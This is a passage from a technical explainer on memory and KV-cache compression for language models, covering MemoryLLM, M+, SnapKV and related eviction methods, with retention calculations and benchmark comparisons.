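Repeated updates might gradually corrupt the pool until the model could no longer use it. To check, Wang and colleagues ran up to 650,000 updates over three days, cycling through the SQuAD and NaturalQA passages in a new order each time. After every update, they asked about the passage the model had just stored. Accuracy showed no sign of decline. This is good evidence that the pool remains usable, and they argue that the model could keep updating indefinitely.

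The test provides no evidence about old facts, because each question concerned a passage whose vectors were all still in the pool. A model that forgot everything except the latest chunk could have passed it. According to the decay formula, a chunk has on average fewer than one of its 256 vectors left in each layer after 164 further updates, and fewer than one left across all 32 layers after 266. Some trace might last longer, since the model writes each chunk while attending to the previous one's vectors, but the experiment didn't look for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their M+ paper that MemoryLLM struggles to recall anything from more than 20,000 tokens back. With passages of 300 to 500 tokens, that is 40 to 67 updates, after which 10% to 26% of the original vectors would remain.

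## M+: storing the dropped vectors and retrieving them later

MemoryLLM permanently deletes 256 vectors in each layer at every update. M+, which Wang and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, moves these vectors to a second, larger memory instead. When a question arrives, a small trained retriever picks out the stored vectors that seem to match it, and the model reads them together with the pool. Wang and colleagues report that this extends recall from under 20,000 tokens to over 160,000 with a similar amount of GPU memory.

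### The long-term store

M+ writes a chunk much as MemoryLLM does, with a pool of $N$ = 10,240 memory tokens per layer. Each update moves 256 tokens from the pool to the layer's long-term store in CPU memory. The paper gives the store's limit as about 150,000 memory tokens per layer. YuWangX's model card for *mplus-8b* gives the exact limit as 153,600, fifteen times the size of the pool.

Each memory token has an age, which records how long ago the model wrote it. To answer a question, each layer retrieves $K_0$ = 2,560 memory tokens from its own store, sorts them by age and places them beside the 10,240 tokens in its pool. Every token of the question can then attend to 12,800 memory tokens. The memory as a whole is still somewhat out of chronological order because the model drops tokens from the pool at random, so a recent token may already be in the store while much older ones remain in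 the pool.

A full store takes about 40 GB. Each memory token has 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers, or 256 KiB at two bytes per number. A full chunk produces one memory token for every two tokens of text, so M+ uses 128 KiB per token of text, the same as the full key-value cache of Llama-3.1-8B. Until the store fills up, M+ therefore hardly reduces the total amount of data. It saves GPU memory by keeping most of the data elsewhere and loading a fixed amount for each question.

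### How the retriever chooses

The retriever consists of two small neural networks with two layers each. One, $f_q$, converts the question's hidden states into short query vectors, and the other, $f_k$, converts memory tokens into short key vectors. Both outputs have one twentieth of the model's hidden size, or about 205 numbers instead of 4,096. The score of a stored memory token $m$ for a question with hidden state $h$ is the dot product

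$$s(h, m) = \langle f_q(h),\, f_k(m) \rangle$$

and the layer retrieves the tokens with the highest scores. M+ computes a token's key vector once, when the token moves to the store, and keeps the two together. The key vectors add only 5% to the store's size, and a search doesn't need to run the stored memory tokens through $f_k$ again.

M+ searches the store once per layer and gives all heads the same 2,560 tokens. Attention could also do the searching, since it already scores every token against a query, but each of the 32 query heads in a Llama-3.1-8B layer would have to search the store separately.

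To train the retriever, Wang and colleagues split a document into chunks $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and write all but the last to the pool. The pool then contains memory tokens from this document, $\theta_+$, and memory tokens that were there before, $\theta_-$. The model processes the last chunk to get its hidden states $h_n$, and training adjusts the two networks to minimize

$$-\log(p_+) - \log(1 - p_-), \qquad p_\pm = \langle f_q(h_n),\, f_k(\theta_\pm) \rangle$$

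The loss is small when the last chunk scores high against memory tokens from its own document and low against all others. The first term is 0.11 when $p_+$ = 0.9 and 2.3 when $p_+$ = 0.1. The formula as printed seems to be missing a step, because a dot product can be any number, while these logarithms need values between 0 and 1. The retriever presumably applies a function that maps the dot products into that range.

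This objective trains the retriever to recognize text from the same document, which is not quite the same as finding the text that answers a question. To answer a question about David's favorite fruit, the model needs the few vectors that encode the apples, but training treats every vector from the picnic passage as equally good. Training also contrasts vectors within a pool of about 10,000 per layer, while the store that the retriever searches in use may be fifteen times as large.

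Bennett and colleagues later used the same kind of store without a trained retriever. Their system groups the stored memory tokens by source document and compares each document's tokens with the question's hidden states, averaged over the middle layers. It then loads the tokens of the best-matching documents. This keeps a document's vectors together, whereas M+ may retrieve different fragments of a passage in different layers.

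### Separate weights for writing and reading

M+ has two sets of LoRA weights, which are small trainable matrices added to the model's existing ones. One set is active when the model compresses a chunk into memory, and the other when it reads from memory to answer. Wang and colleagues expected that separating these tasks would make learning easier, and they cite T5, an earlier language model that did slightly worse when its encoder and decoder shared weights. They don't test M+ with a single set, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

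Training M+ took much longer than the three days MemoryLLM needed, and it had three stages. The starting model was Llama-3.1-8B according to the paper, but the older Llama-3-8B is listed in the model card. The revisit distance in the last column is the average number of chunks the model writes to memory after it has read most of a document and before it has to predict the ending.

| Stage | Training text | Memory tokens read per layer | Revisit distance |
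|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly short web documents, 1.2 million steps over four weeks | 12,800 from the pool | about 60 |
| 2 | Documents of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens mixed with web text, about one week | 12,800 from the pool | about 60 |
| 3 | Other long documents from the same source | 10,240 from the pool and 2,560 from the store | about 200 |

In stage 2, four ranges of document length and a sample of ordinary web text each made up a fifth of the data. Wang and colleagues left out documents of more than 64,000 tokens because these were mostly books and lacked variety. No document was therefore long enough for the model to practice recall at 160,000 tokens, so it relied on revisits to practice longer distances. With full chunks, a revisit distance of 200 is about 102,000 tokens. By then, fewer than two of a chunk's 256 memory tokens should remain in a layer's pool, so the model can reduce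 its error on such an ending only by using the store.

Wang and colleagues used 12,800 memory tokens because their eight A100 GPUs could train with that many alongside 2,048 tokens of ordinary text. They tried a configuration that allowed a longer context but ran into software incompatibilities when saving the model. When they added the store in stage 3, they shrank the pool to make room for the retrieved tokens. They expect M+ could read far more at once with a larger budget.

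### A fact from 160,000 tokens back

Suppose M+ reads a passage of 512 tokens and then another 160,000 tokens of unrelated text. In full chunks, that is about 312 updates. The expected number of the passage's memory tokens left in a layer's pool is

$$256 \times \left(1 - \frac{256}{10{,}240}\right)^{312} \approx 0.1$$

About three of the original 8,192 vectors remain across all 32 layers. Anything else the model recalls about the passage has to come from the store.

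The store starts with 5,120 memory tokens per layer and gains 256 at each update, so it should hold about 85,000 by this point. Wang and colleagues report a similar figure, 81,276. In their tests with SQuAD, the retriever found around 30% of the target passage's tokens, or about 77 of 256 per layer. A random selection of 2,560 from 81,276 would have found about 3%.

The retriever is therefore ten times better than chance, although it misses most of the target. It returns 2,560 tokens, enough to include all 256 of the target's vectors, but about 2,480 of the tokens come from other passages. The target's vectors make up 0.6% of the memory tokens that the question can attend to.

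Retrieving 30% of the target's tokens may still be enough, because latent memories of this kind can work when only some of their tokens are available. The table compares how many of a chunk's 256 memory tokens a layer can read, on average, in the model without a store and in M+. The last column uses a fixed retrieval rate of 30% of the target's tokens in the store, which is an approximation.

| Text since the fact | Updates | Pool of 12,800, no store | M+ pool alone | M+ pool and retrieved tokens |
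|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 20 | 171 | 154 | 185 |
| 31,000 tokens | 60 | 76 | 56 | 116 |
| 51,000 tokens | 100 | 34 | 20 | 91 |
| 102,000 tokens | 200 | 5 | 2 | 78 |
| 160,000 tokens | 312 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 77 |

Under this assumption, M+ can read as much of the target after 160,000 tokens as the model without a store can after about 31,000. That amount hardly changes between 100,000 and 160,000 tokens, since nearly all of the target is already in the store. Recall could still get worse over that range if more of the competing vectors resemble the target.

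A model that can read more of a passage's vectors doesn't necessarily answer more questions correctly. After 50 updates, M+ should be able to read about half of the target passage's vectors, compared with 36% for MemoryLLM with a pool of 12,800. Yet Yan and colleagues measured almost the same accuracy on NaturalQA, 17.6% for M+ and 17.4% for MemoryLLM.

### When the store fills up

With a limit of 153,600 memory tokens and 5,120 already there at the start, the store has room for

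$$\frac{153{,}600 - 5{,}120}{256} = 580$$

updates, or about 297,000 tokens of text in full chunks. After that, M+ deletes the oldest memory tokens to make room for new ones.

The first passage should survive a little longer than this, because the initial pool and store together contain 15,360 memory tokens that are older than anything in the text. If M+ counts them as the oldest, deleting them will take another 60 updates, so the first passage would start to disappear after about 640 updates, or 328,000 tokens. The pool thins out every chunk gradually, but the store works like a queue and deletes about one chunk's worth of its oldest vectors at each update. A fact could therefore remain retrievable for more than 300,000 tokens and then disappear within a few updates.

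In MemoryLLM, a short chunk displaces as many memory tokens as a long one. If M+ follows the same rule, short inputs would fill the store after much less text. A chatbot that writes each 50-token message separately would fill it after 29,000 tokens, so an application would do better to collect messages into full chunks before writing them.

The retention tests stopped at about 160,000 tokens, when the store was little more than half full, so they did not measure recall after deletion begins. YuWangX notes that the store could be larger than 153,600 tokens. A larger store would delay deletion, but the retriever would have to find the same 256 vectors among more stored vectors.

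### Removing the store or the retriever

M+ differs from the original MemoryLLM in its base model, training data, pool size and adapters, as well as its store. To isolate the store's effect, Wang and colleagues compared M+ with their model from the end of stage 2, which reads 12,800 memory tokens from its pool and has no store. That model retained facts for up to about 50,000 tokens on SQuAD and 30,000 on NaturalQA, while M+ retained them for over 160,000. (The paper's text has "50 tokens" and "30 tokens", evidently a misprint for thousands.)

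Both models read 12,800 memory tokens per layer, which makes the comparison fair in one important respect. But M+ also went through another stage of training, with revisits at more than three times the distance, so some of its advantage at moderate distances may come from the extra training. Testing a version trained through stage 3 without the store would have separated the effect of training from that of the store. At 160,000 tokens, the extra training alone is unlikely to explain the advantage, because the stage 2 model's pool would contain on average half a vector per layer from the original passage.

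Even the stage 2 model retains facts over longer distances than the original MemoryLLM, whose recall was poor beyond 20,000 tokens. Its larger pool partly explains this. With $N/K$ at 50 instead of 30, each vector lasts about 1.7 times as long, which would extend 20,000 tokens to about 33,000, close to the result on NaturalQA. The model retains facts over even longer distances on SQuAD, which suggests that the stronger base model or the additional training also helped.

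Wang and colleagues also measured how well the models from the three stages predicted 1,000 held-out documents of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. The prediction error fell with each stage and was lowest for M+. This is weaker evidence for the store than the retention tests, because each stage also added training on long text.

Another ablation replaced the trained retriever with attention scores. This version stored keys and values instead of hidden states, following H2O, an earlier KV eviction method. For each token it generated, every head picked the 2,560 stored entries with the highest attention scores and read them along with the usual pool. M+ with its trained retriever recalled substantially more on SQuAD and NaturalQA.

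The result supports training a retriever, but it probably makes attention look worse at searching than it is. M+ learned in stage 3 to use what its own retriever selects, and the paper mentions no comparable training for the attention version. The experiment also doesn't isolate the search method, because M+ gives all heads in a layer the same tokens, while the attention version let each head choose its own.

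### The time it takes

Wang and colleagues timed the models on a single H100 GPU. Llama-3.1-8B processed a prompt of 131,071 tokens and predicted the next one. M+ wrote the first 129,024 tokens to memory in 252 updates, then predicted the same token from the remaining 2,047.

The stage 1 model, which has no store, was slightly slower than plain Llama-3.1-8B on inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens but faster at 128,000. It was probably slower on the shorter inputs because it processes 256 old memory tokens with each chunk of 512 tokens, so it runs 50% more vectors through every layer. But its attention computation grows only linearly with the length of the text, which would outweigh the extra work on long enough inputs. M+ took longer than the stage 1 model, mainly because of retrieval.

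M+ can also keep the pool in CPU memory and load each layer's part onto the GPU when the computation reaches that layer. At 128,000 tokens this added one second, or 3%, so M+ must take roughly 33 seconds in total. Singh's formula gives about nine seconds for Llama-3.1-8B at the same length. A calculated time isn't directly comparable with a measured one, but the gap suggests that M+ might be no faster than a well-optimized ordinary model at this length.

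Retrieval also adds a delay to each question. In *MemOnce*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a newer latent memory that searches once and uses the result in every layer. They report that finding and loading the memories takes 64.2 milliseconds, and that the layer-by-layer retrieval in M+ takes more than 12 times as long. That would be over three quarters of a second, which is noticeable in a conversation. The measurement comes from the developers of a competing system, but Wang and colleagues also say they want to reduce communication between the CPU and GPU.

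### Random dropping and limited attention between chunks

Wang and colleagues acknowledge two sources of loss, which they say explain why M+ does worse than plain Llama-3.1-8B on some questions about shorter documents.

One is random dropping. For an input of 8,000 tokens, M+ writes about 6,000 to memory in 12 chunks and reads the rest directly. The 12 chunks produce 3,072 memory tokens per layer, and the paper calculates that 316 of them get dropped from the pool. This calculation uses a pool of 12,800, the size before stage 3. With the 10,240 that M+ actually has, the number that remain is

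$$\sum_{i=0}^{11} 256 \left(1 - \frac{256}{10{,}240}\right)^{i} \approx 2{,}683$$

so the pool drops about 389, or 13%. For an input of 16,000 tokens, it drops about 1,970 of 7,168, or 27%.

Until the store is full, M+ keeps every vector it randomly drops from the pool, but the retriever can find only some of them, and the model can't use the rest. At 8,000 tokens, the effect of dropping should be modest, since 87% of the document's vectors are still in the pool.

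The store does not address the other loss, limited attention between chunks. Like MemoryLLM, M+ writes each chunk to memory with direct access only to the 256 newest memory tokens. It uses the retriever only when reading from memory to answer or continue a text. If a novel names a ship's captain in the first chapter and later says only that "the captain" sold the ship, M+ writes the later passage to memory without access to the name. To identify who sold the ship, it would have to retrieve vectors from both passages and connect them while answering.

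## SnapKV: choosing which cached tokens to keep

Unlike MemoryLLM and M+, which need training before they can compress text, KV eviction needs no training. Its methods differ mainly in how they choose which entries to keep.

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced StreamingLLM, which chooses tokens by position, keeping the first four and the most recent ones. Attention weights must add up to one, so even a query that matches nothing well has to put its weight somewhere. Models learn to put it on the first few tokens, which all later tokens can see. Deleting those tokens distorts the weights of everything that remains. With only the latest 1,024 tokens of a long book in its cache, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 5,158. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it had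 5.40. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly matters. The model still loses every fact from the middle of the text.

*H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, adds up the attention that each cached token has received so far. When the cache is full, it deletes the token with the lowest total at each step, while protecting the most recent tokens. These totals favor older tokens, which more queries have had a chance to attend to, and *Ada-KV* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2024) notes that H2O often deletes recent tokens by mistake as a result. H2O can also lose distant facts. A ship's name that appears once may receive little attention until someone asks for it, and by then H2O may have deleted it.

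### The selection, step by step

Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SnapKV*, ignore most of this history. They let only the last few tokens of the prompt, the observation window, decide what to keep. For a prompt of $N$ tokens, a window of $W$ tokens and a cache budget of $B$, each head in each layer does the following:

1. It computes keys and values for the whole prompt, using full attention.
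2. For each token $t$ in the window, it takes the attention weight on every earlier token $i$:

$$a_{t,i} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

3. It adds up these weights over the window, which gives each earlier token a score:

$$s_i = \sum_{t=N-W+1}^{N} a_{t,i}$$

4. It smooths the scores by pooling. With max pooling, each token gets the highest score among itself and its $r$ neighbors on either side:

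$$\tilde{s}_i = \max_{|j-i| \le r} s_j$$

5. It keeps the $k = B - W$ tokens with the highest smoothed scores, deletes the other earlier tokens, and appends the keys and values of the window.

SnapKV does not compress a prompt shorter than the budget. The experiments used windows of 16 to 64 tokens and pooling over 5 to 13 positions.

In the original code, the softmax also covers tokens inside the window, so a window token that attends mostly to its neighbors has less influence on the scores. In *A3C3*, Yildirim, Huang and Chen (2026), two of whom helped design SnapKV, normalize over only the earlier tokens, so every window token has the same influence.

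With a budget of 1,024 tokens, each head selects its own 1,024, so one head may keep the ship's name while another deletes it. Separate selections are a problem in models such as Llama-3.1-8B, where four query heads share one set of keys and values. The original SnapKV copied the shared entries for each query head, which made the compressed cache four times larger than necessary. Feng and colleagues fixed this by averaging the attention weights within each group. A budget of 1,024 then takes 128 MiB in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 16 GiB for a full context.

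SnapKV has no special rule for the first tokens of the prompt. It probably doesn't need one, since those tokens attract so much attention that they should score highly anyway.

### How pooling saves a phone number

Li and colleagues added pooling because a model that keeps only the highest-scoring tokens might retrieve part of a fact, such as the country code of a phone number, and invent the rest. They suggest that attention concentrates on the start of an important passage, and that the model then copies what follows. It can't do this if those later tokens have been evicted.

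Suppose the text reads "Ana's phone is +44 555 0142. Ben called", followed by a two-token window containing a request for Ana's number. The table shows invented scores for a head that can keep five tokens and pools over five positions ($r = 2$).

| Token | Score | Kept without pooling | Score after pooling | Kept with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.30 | yes | 0.35 | no |
| 's | 0.05 | no | 0.35 | no |
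| phone | 0.35 | yes | 0.60 | yes |
| is | 0.10 | no | 0.60 | yes |
| +44 | 0.60 | yes | 0.60 | yes |
| 555 | 0.08 | no | 0.60 | yes |
| 0142 | 0.06 | no | 0.60 | yes |
| . | 0.12 | yes | 0.15 | no |
| Ben | 0.15 | yes | 0.15 | no |
| called | 0.04 | no | 0.15 | no |

Without pooling, the head keeps "+44" but drops the rest of the number, keeping "Ben" and a full stop instead. Pooling spreads the high score of "+44" to its neighbors, so the head keeps the whole number. However, it also keeps "is" and drops "Ana". The entries for the number may still carry some information about whose it is, since the model computed them after processing her name.

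Yildirim and colleagues point out that pooling doesn't guarantee that neighbors are kept, because the head still keeps only the top $k$ positions. If it could keep only four tokens, it would have to drop one of the five tied at 0.60, which could be "0142".

Li and colleagues tested pooling with Mistral-7B on long lists in which each line assigned a random five-digit number to an invented name. The model had to return the number for one name. With pooling, it returned the correct number from lists of up to about 16,000 tokens, but it did much worse without pooling. Max and average pooling performed about equally well.

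### What the 2024 experiments found

SnapKV assumes that the tokens the window attends to are the ones the model will need for its answer. Li and colleagues tested this on conversations with prompts of over 3,000 tokens and responses of over 512. They split the prompts into 128-token windows and compared the earlier tokens each window attended to most with those the model used while generating. The last window matched best, and the match remained close throughout the response. This supports the choice of window, though later tests of SnapKV used windows at most half as long.

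The best-known result comes from a needle test that Li and colleagues ran on LWM-Text-Chat-1M, a seven-billion-parameter model with a nominal context of one million tokens. They limited each head to 1,024 tokens, including a window of 16, and tested documents of up to 380,000 tokens. The model found the needle in documents of up to about 140,000 tokens, with a small loss of accuracy beyond that. With the full cache, the software ran out of memory at 33,000 tokens, so it is unclear whether the later misses came from eviction or from the model itself. The needle test also suits SnapKV, because the window normally contains the question.

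Command-R, a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 9.82 with a budget of 4,096 tokens and 9.87 with the full cache, averaged over all needle positions and prompt lengths up to 128,000 tokens. In another test, the model answered questions from about 200 documents, and SnapKV raised its accuracy by 5.4% relative to the full cache. Li and colleagues suggest that deleting irrelevant material helped the model focus. This is plausible, since removing tokens leaves more attention weight for the rest, but accuracy fell slightly with 30 or 100 documents.

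They also ran four models on LongBench with budgets of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096. The prompts averaged about 13,000 tokens, so the smallest budget removed 92% of the cache. These are some of the scores for Mistral-7B:

| Task | Full cache | SnapKV, 1,024 | SnapKV, 2,048 | SnapKV, 4,096 | H2O, 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a scientific paper (Qasper) | 33.1 | 29.5 | 32.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
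| Questions across documents (HotpotQA) | 42.8 | 40.9 | 41.7 | 42.3 | 36.5 |
| Finding a passage | 87.0 | 88.6 | 87.4 | 86.2 | 86.4 |
| Summarizing government reports | 32.9 | 25.9 | 28.8 | 30.7 | 30.0 |

SnapKV outperformed H2O on 11 of 16 tasks with a quarter of the cache budget. Li and colleagues call SnapKV's losses relative to the full cache negligible. That is fair for most tasks, but not for summarizing government reports, where the four models lost 19% to 29% of their scores at a budget of 1,024. A summary has to draw on the whole report, while the answer to a factual question may depend on a single sentence.

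### Different questions select different tokens

Li and colleagues also gave a model the same document with different instructions, and compared the tokens that each instruction and its response attended to most. These tokens differed considerably between instructions. They argue that this favors SnapKV, which chooses tokens anew for each prompt, over methods that give each token a fixed importance.

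The same result shows why a cache compressed for one question may be useless for another. If a user asks who commanded a ship, the window selects tokens about the captain. If the user then asks what the ship cost, SnapKV may already have deleted the tokens that give the price, and the model would have to read the document again.

In a separate test, the tokens SnapKV selected matched those the model used in its response, whether the question came before or after the document. This shows that SnapKV doesn't depend on the question being in the last few tokens. But in both cases the model had read the question before SnapKV selected the tokens, so the result doesn't extend to questions that arrive after compression.

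### Speed, and the memory needed to read the prompt

SnapKV saves time mainly while the model writes its answer. With two prompts of 16,000 tokens each, LWM-Text-Chat-1M took less than 40 milliseconds per token using SnapKV with a budget of 2,048 cached tokens, compared with over 100 using the full cache. Li and colleagues report a speedup of 3.6 times. SnapKV's time per token stayed constant as prompts got longer, whereas the full cache's grew in proportion to prompt length.

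The SnapKV paper also reports an 8.2-fold improvement in memory efficiency, which is the ratio between the longest prompts that fit on the GPU with SnapKV (131,000 tokens) and without it (16,000). This probably overstates what eviction alone achieves. LWM builds on Llama-2-7B, whose cache takes 512 KiB per token, so the caches for two prompts of 16,000 tokens should need only about 16 GiB of the GPU's 80 GB. Something else in the baseline software must have used much of the remaining memory.

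The model still has to process the entire prompt before SnapKV can delete anything, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, so SnapKV doesn't shorten the time it takes to read the prompt. It also can't help a model that already handles long texts badly.

Peak memory depends on when the software deletes entries. Feng and colleagues compress each layer's cache as soon as that layer has processed the prompt. For a full context in Llama-3.1-8B, the software then holds only one layer's uncompressed cache at a time, which takes 512 MiB, plus the working memory for that layer's computation. But software that splits a long prompt into pieces, and runs each piece through all the layers before starting the next, can't delete entries until it processes the last piece, which contains the window. It needs room for the full 16 GiB cache, even if only 128 MiB will remain.

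### Dividing the budget among layers and heads

SnapKV gives every head in every layer the same budget. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PyramidKV*, argue that this wastes space, because they found that attention spreads widely in the lower layers and concentrates on a few tokens in the upper ones. PyramidKV selects tokens much as SnapKV does but gives lower layers more room. With $m$ layers and a total budget of $k^{\text{total}}$ outside the window, the top and bottom layers get

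$$k^{m-1} = \frac{k^{\text{total}}}{\beta m}, \qquad k^{0} = \frac{2k^{\text{total}}}{m} - k^{m-1}$$

and the budget falls by equal steps in between. Cai and colleagues set $\beta = 20$. In a model with 32 layers and an average of 128 tokens per layer, the bottom layer would keep about 250 tokens and the top layer about 6.

This helps mostly when the cache is very small. With an average of 64 tokens per layer, Llama-3-8B scored 34.8 on LongBench, compared with 33.1 with SnapKV and 41.5 with the full cache. Much of the gain came from TREC, which tests whether the model can classify questions by following examples. The TREC score rose from 38.5 to 58, while the HotpotQA score fell from 37.3 to 35.1. At a budget of 2,048 tokens, the two methods were nearly equal.

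Small budgets are riskier when a model has to reason at length. *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) tested PyramidKV on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B solved 79% of them with a cache of 512 tokens, 38% with 256 and 3% with 128. The problems themselves are short, so with the smaller caches PyramidKV probably evicted parts of the model's own working.

Ada-KV, the method of Feng and colleagues, divides the budget among the heads within a layer. It pools the attention weights of all heads, takes the largest ones up to the layer's budget, and counts how many belong to each head. That count becomes the head's share, so a head that spreads its attention over many tokens gets more room than one that concentrates on a few. If the layer has $h$ heads and $A_i^j$ is the weight that head $i$ gives to token $j$, the change in the layer's output satisfies

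$$\|y - \hat{y}\|_1 \le 2C\left(h - \sum_{i=1}^{h} \sum_{j \in \text{kept}_i} A_i^j\right)$$

where $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the outputs before and after eviction, and $C$ depends on the size of the value vectors. The bound shrinks as the kept tokens account for more of the attention. In a small example with three heads, Ada-KV's division raises the kept weight from 2.26 to 2.48 out of 3, which lowers the bound by 30%. To protect heads with very concentrated attention, the published algorithm still divides four fifths of the budget evenly.

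On LongBench with Llama-3.1-8B, at an average budget of 1,024 cached tokens per head, Ada-KV raised SnapKV's score only from 47.8 to 48.2. The full cache scored 49.2. Ada-KV helped more when the question was hidden during compression, raising the score on RULER from 44.0 to 53.3 with a fifth of the cache. RULER is a set of synthetic tests that includes many needle tasks.

The bound applies to the attention weights at the moment of eviction, but later queries may produce quite different weights. In *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction*, Geh, Israel and colleagues (2026) prove that even for the current output, deciding whether some subset of a given size preserves it well enough is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. They also show that keeping the top-scoring tokens can introduce an arbitrarily large error. After eviction, the softmax spreads the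 deleted tokens' weight over the remaining tokens. If the remaining tokens held 60% of the attention, each one's weight grows by two thirds, whether or not its value vector resembles those of the deleted tokens.

Geh and colleagues instead choose tokens at random, favoring those with high scores, and then correct the weights. Their method matched or beat SnapKV and similar methods in many of their tests, although their LongBench prompts were shorter than 3,000 tokens. It also kept more tokens in the lower layers, which supports PyramidKV's larger cache allocation for those layers.

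### SnapKV in 2025 and 2026

Researchers often run SnapKV through KVPress, Nvidia's software for testing cache compression. Commercial adoption has been slower. According to *SnapStream* (Li, Farahini and colleagues, 2025), common serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang make it hard to change how attention works, and operators don't know how eviction affects the accuracy of recent models.

SnapStream combines SnapKV, which compresses only the prompt, with StreamingLLM. After reading the prompt, it keeps the first tokens, a window of recent tokens, and the tokens SnapKV selects from those in between. While the model writes, each new token replaces the oldest one in the recent window, so the cache doesn't grow. SambaNova, a maker of AI chips, has used SnapStream in production with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. Cutting the cache from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 let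 the system serve four times as many requests at once and produce 4.2 times as many tokens per second.

Some of the SnapStream paper's results are less favorable than the minimal loss of accuracy it describes. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 48.7% on LongBench-v2, a harder successor to LongBench with prompts averaging 85,000 tokens. With a cache of 8,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B still found a passkey in a long text every time, but its accuracy at looking up one key among many similar key-value pairs fell from 87% to 59%. SAGE-KV, a related method that uses only the last token's attention and no pooling, scored 1% on the same task, so SnapKV's window and pooling evidently help.

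## What cache eviction loses when the question comes after compression

Once SnapKV has deleted a token's key and value, the model can restore them only by processing the text again, if the text is still available. Later tokens may retain some information about the deleted one, but Mistral 7B's failure to retrieve facts from beyond its sliding window suggests that this information seldom helps much.

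How much a deletion matters depends on the question. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, work out what removing one token does to the output of an attention head. If a query gives token $i$ the weight $a_i$, the token's value is $v_i$ and the head's full output is $o$, the removal takes away

$$\Delta_i = \frac{a_i}{1-a_i}\,(v_i - o)$$

Suppose the token holds the price of a ship. While a user asks about the captain, the token might get a weight of 0.001, and deleting it changes almost nothing. If the next question is about the price, the weight might be 0.6. The fraction is then 1.5, about 1,500 times as large as before. SnapKV decides whether to keep the token before the second question arrives, so it can use only the first weight.

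SnapKV normally does query-aware compression, which chooses what to keep after the question has arrived. Query-agnostic compression has to choose earlier. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *KVzip*, state its aim as a smaller cache that satisfies

$$f(q \mid \text{KV}_{\text{evicted}}) \approx f(q \mid \text{KV}) \quad \text{for every question } q$$

where $f$ is the model's answer. A query-aware method needs this to hold for only one $q$, which is much easier.

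### Reusing a cache compressed for another question

SQuAD is useful for testing this difference because each passage comes with several questions. Kim and colleagues ran SnapKV on it with Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. In the first, the model reprocessed the passage for each question and SnapKV compressed the cache again. In the second, SnapKV compressed the cache for the first question, and the model reused that cache for the rest. Accuracy was high with fresh compression and fell significantly with reuse.

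They also show why, using a passage about the statues and buildings of a Catholic school. One question asks to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared at Lourdes in 1858, and another asks what stands in front of the Main Building. Many of the entries that got high attention for one question got little for the other, so a cache that keeps the entries with the highest attention for the Lourdes question may well lose those needed to answer the one about the Main Building.

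Compressing the cache again for each question avoids the problem but gives up much of the benefit. Park and Hwang (2026), in *TaskPress*, timed 50 questions about a text of 8,000 tokens. Reprocessing the text for each question took 57 seconds in total, compared with 25 for a cache compressed once and reused. Keeping the full cache and making a compressed copy for each question took 26 seconds, but the two caches together needed five times as much memory as the compressed one alone.

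*SCBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that reuses each text for several questions. It has 931 sessions across 12 tasks, with about five questions per session and an average input of 227,000 tokens. The questions either follow one another in a single conversation or arrive as separate requests. In a conversation, the prompt includes the correct answers to earlier questions rather than the model's own, so one mistake doesn't cause the next. For separate requests, a method has to compress the text without seeing any question.

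They tested 13 methods on eight models. Methods that shrink the cache did well on the first question and got worse on later ones, while methods that kept the whole cache and saved computation while reading the prompt held up much better. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B when SnapKV kept one entry in 32:

| Task | Full cache, conversation | SnapKV, conversation | Full cache, separate requests | SnapKV, separate requests |
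|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding exact strings | 57.1 | 6.1 | 29.5 | 0.3 |
| Finding passages by meaning | 36.9 | 18.4 | 36.4 | 14.2 |
| Using the text as a whole | 35.1 | 37.9 | 43.6 | 35.7 |
| Two tasks in one session | 65.7 | 21.1 | 39.2 | 10.7 |

The third row covers summaries, learning from many examples, and statistics over a long list of numbers. On these tasks, SnapKV even beat the full cache in conversations. Li and colleagues point out that some texts, such as the repetitive filler in many needle tests, are highly compressible, and that success on them may overstate what a method can do. By contrast, in one of their exact-string tasks, the model sees 2,500 pairs of random 36-character strings and must return the partner of one of them. No part of the list can be predicted from the rest, so a small cache can hold only a small part of it.

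This makes SCBench less clean as a test of reuse than it first appears. In a separate comparison, SnapKV's score for finding passages by meaning fell from 19.0 with the question in view to 9.7 without it, which is a large loss. But its score for exact strings was 0.0 either way, so the budget was too small for that task whether or not SnapKV had the question. (The 9.7 also doesn't match the 14.2 in the main results.)

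Kim and colleagues tested SnapKV, H2O and PyramidKV on Qwen2.5-7B with different cache budgets, hiding the questions during compression. On tasks that require finding particular strings or sentences, these methods got noticeably worse even when they kept 90% of the cache. Deleting a tenth of the entries can remove those needed to answer the next question.

### Evicting one token later

SnapKV can lose the answer even when the question is in the prompt. Kang and Yoo (2026), in *When to Evict, Not What to Keep*, ran a needle test on Qwen2.5-7B with texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and a budget of only 32 tokens per head. Over 150 trials, the model recovered 74.7% of the words of the expected answers with SnapKV, compared with 98.9% with the full cache and 42.1% with H2O.

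Kang and Yoo then delayed the eviction until the model had generated the first two tokens of its answer with the full cache. Reading the prompt already produces the first token, so this delays eviction by one generated token. The delay raised the score to 100%.

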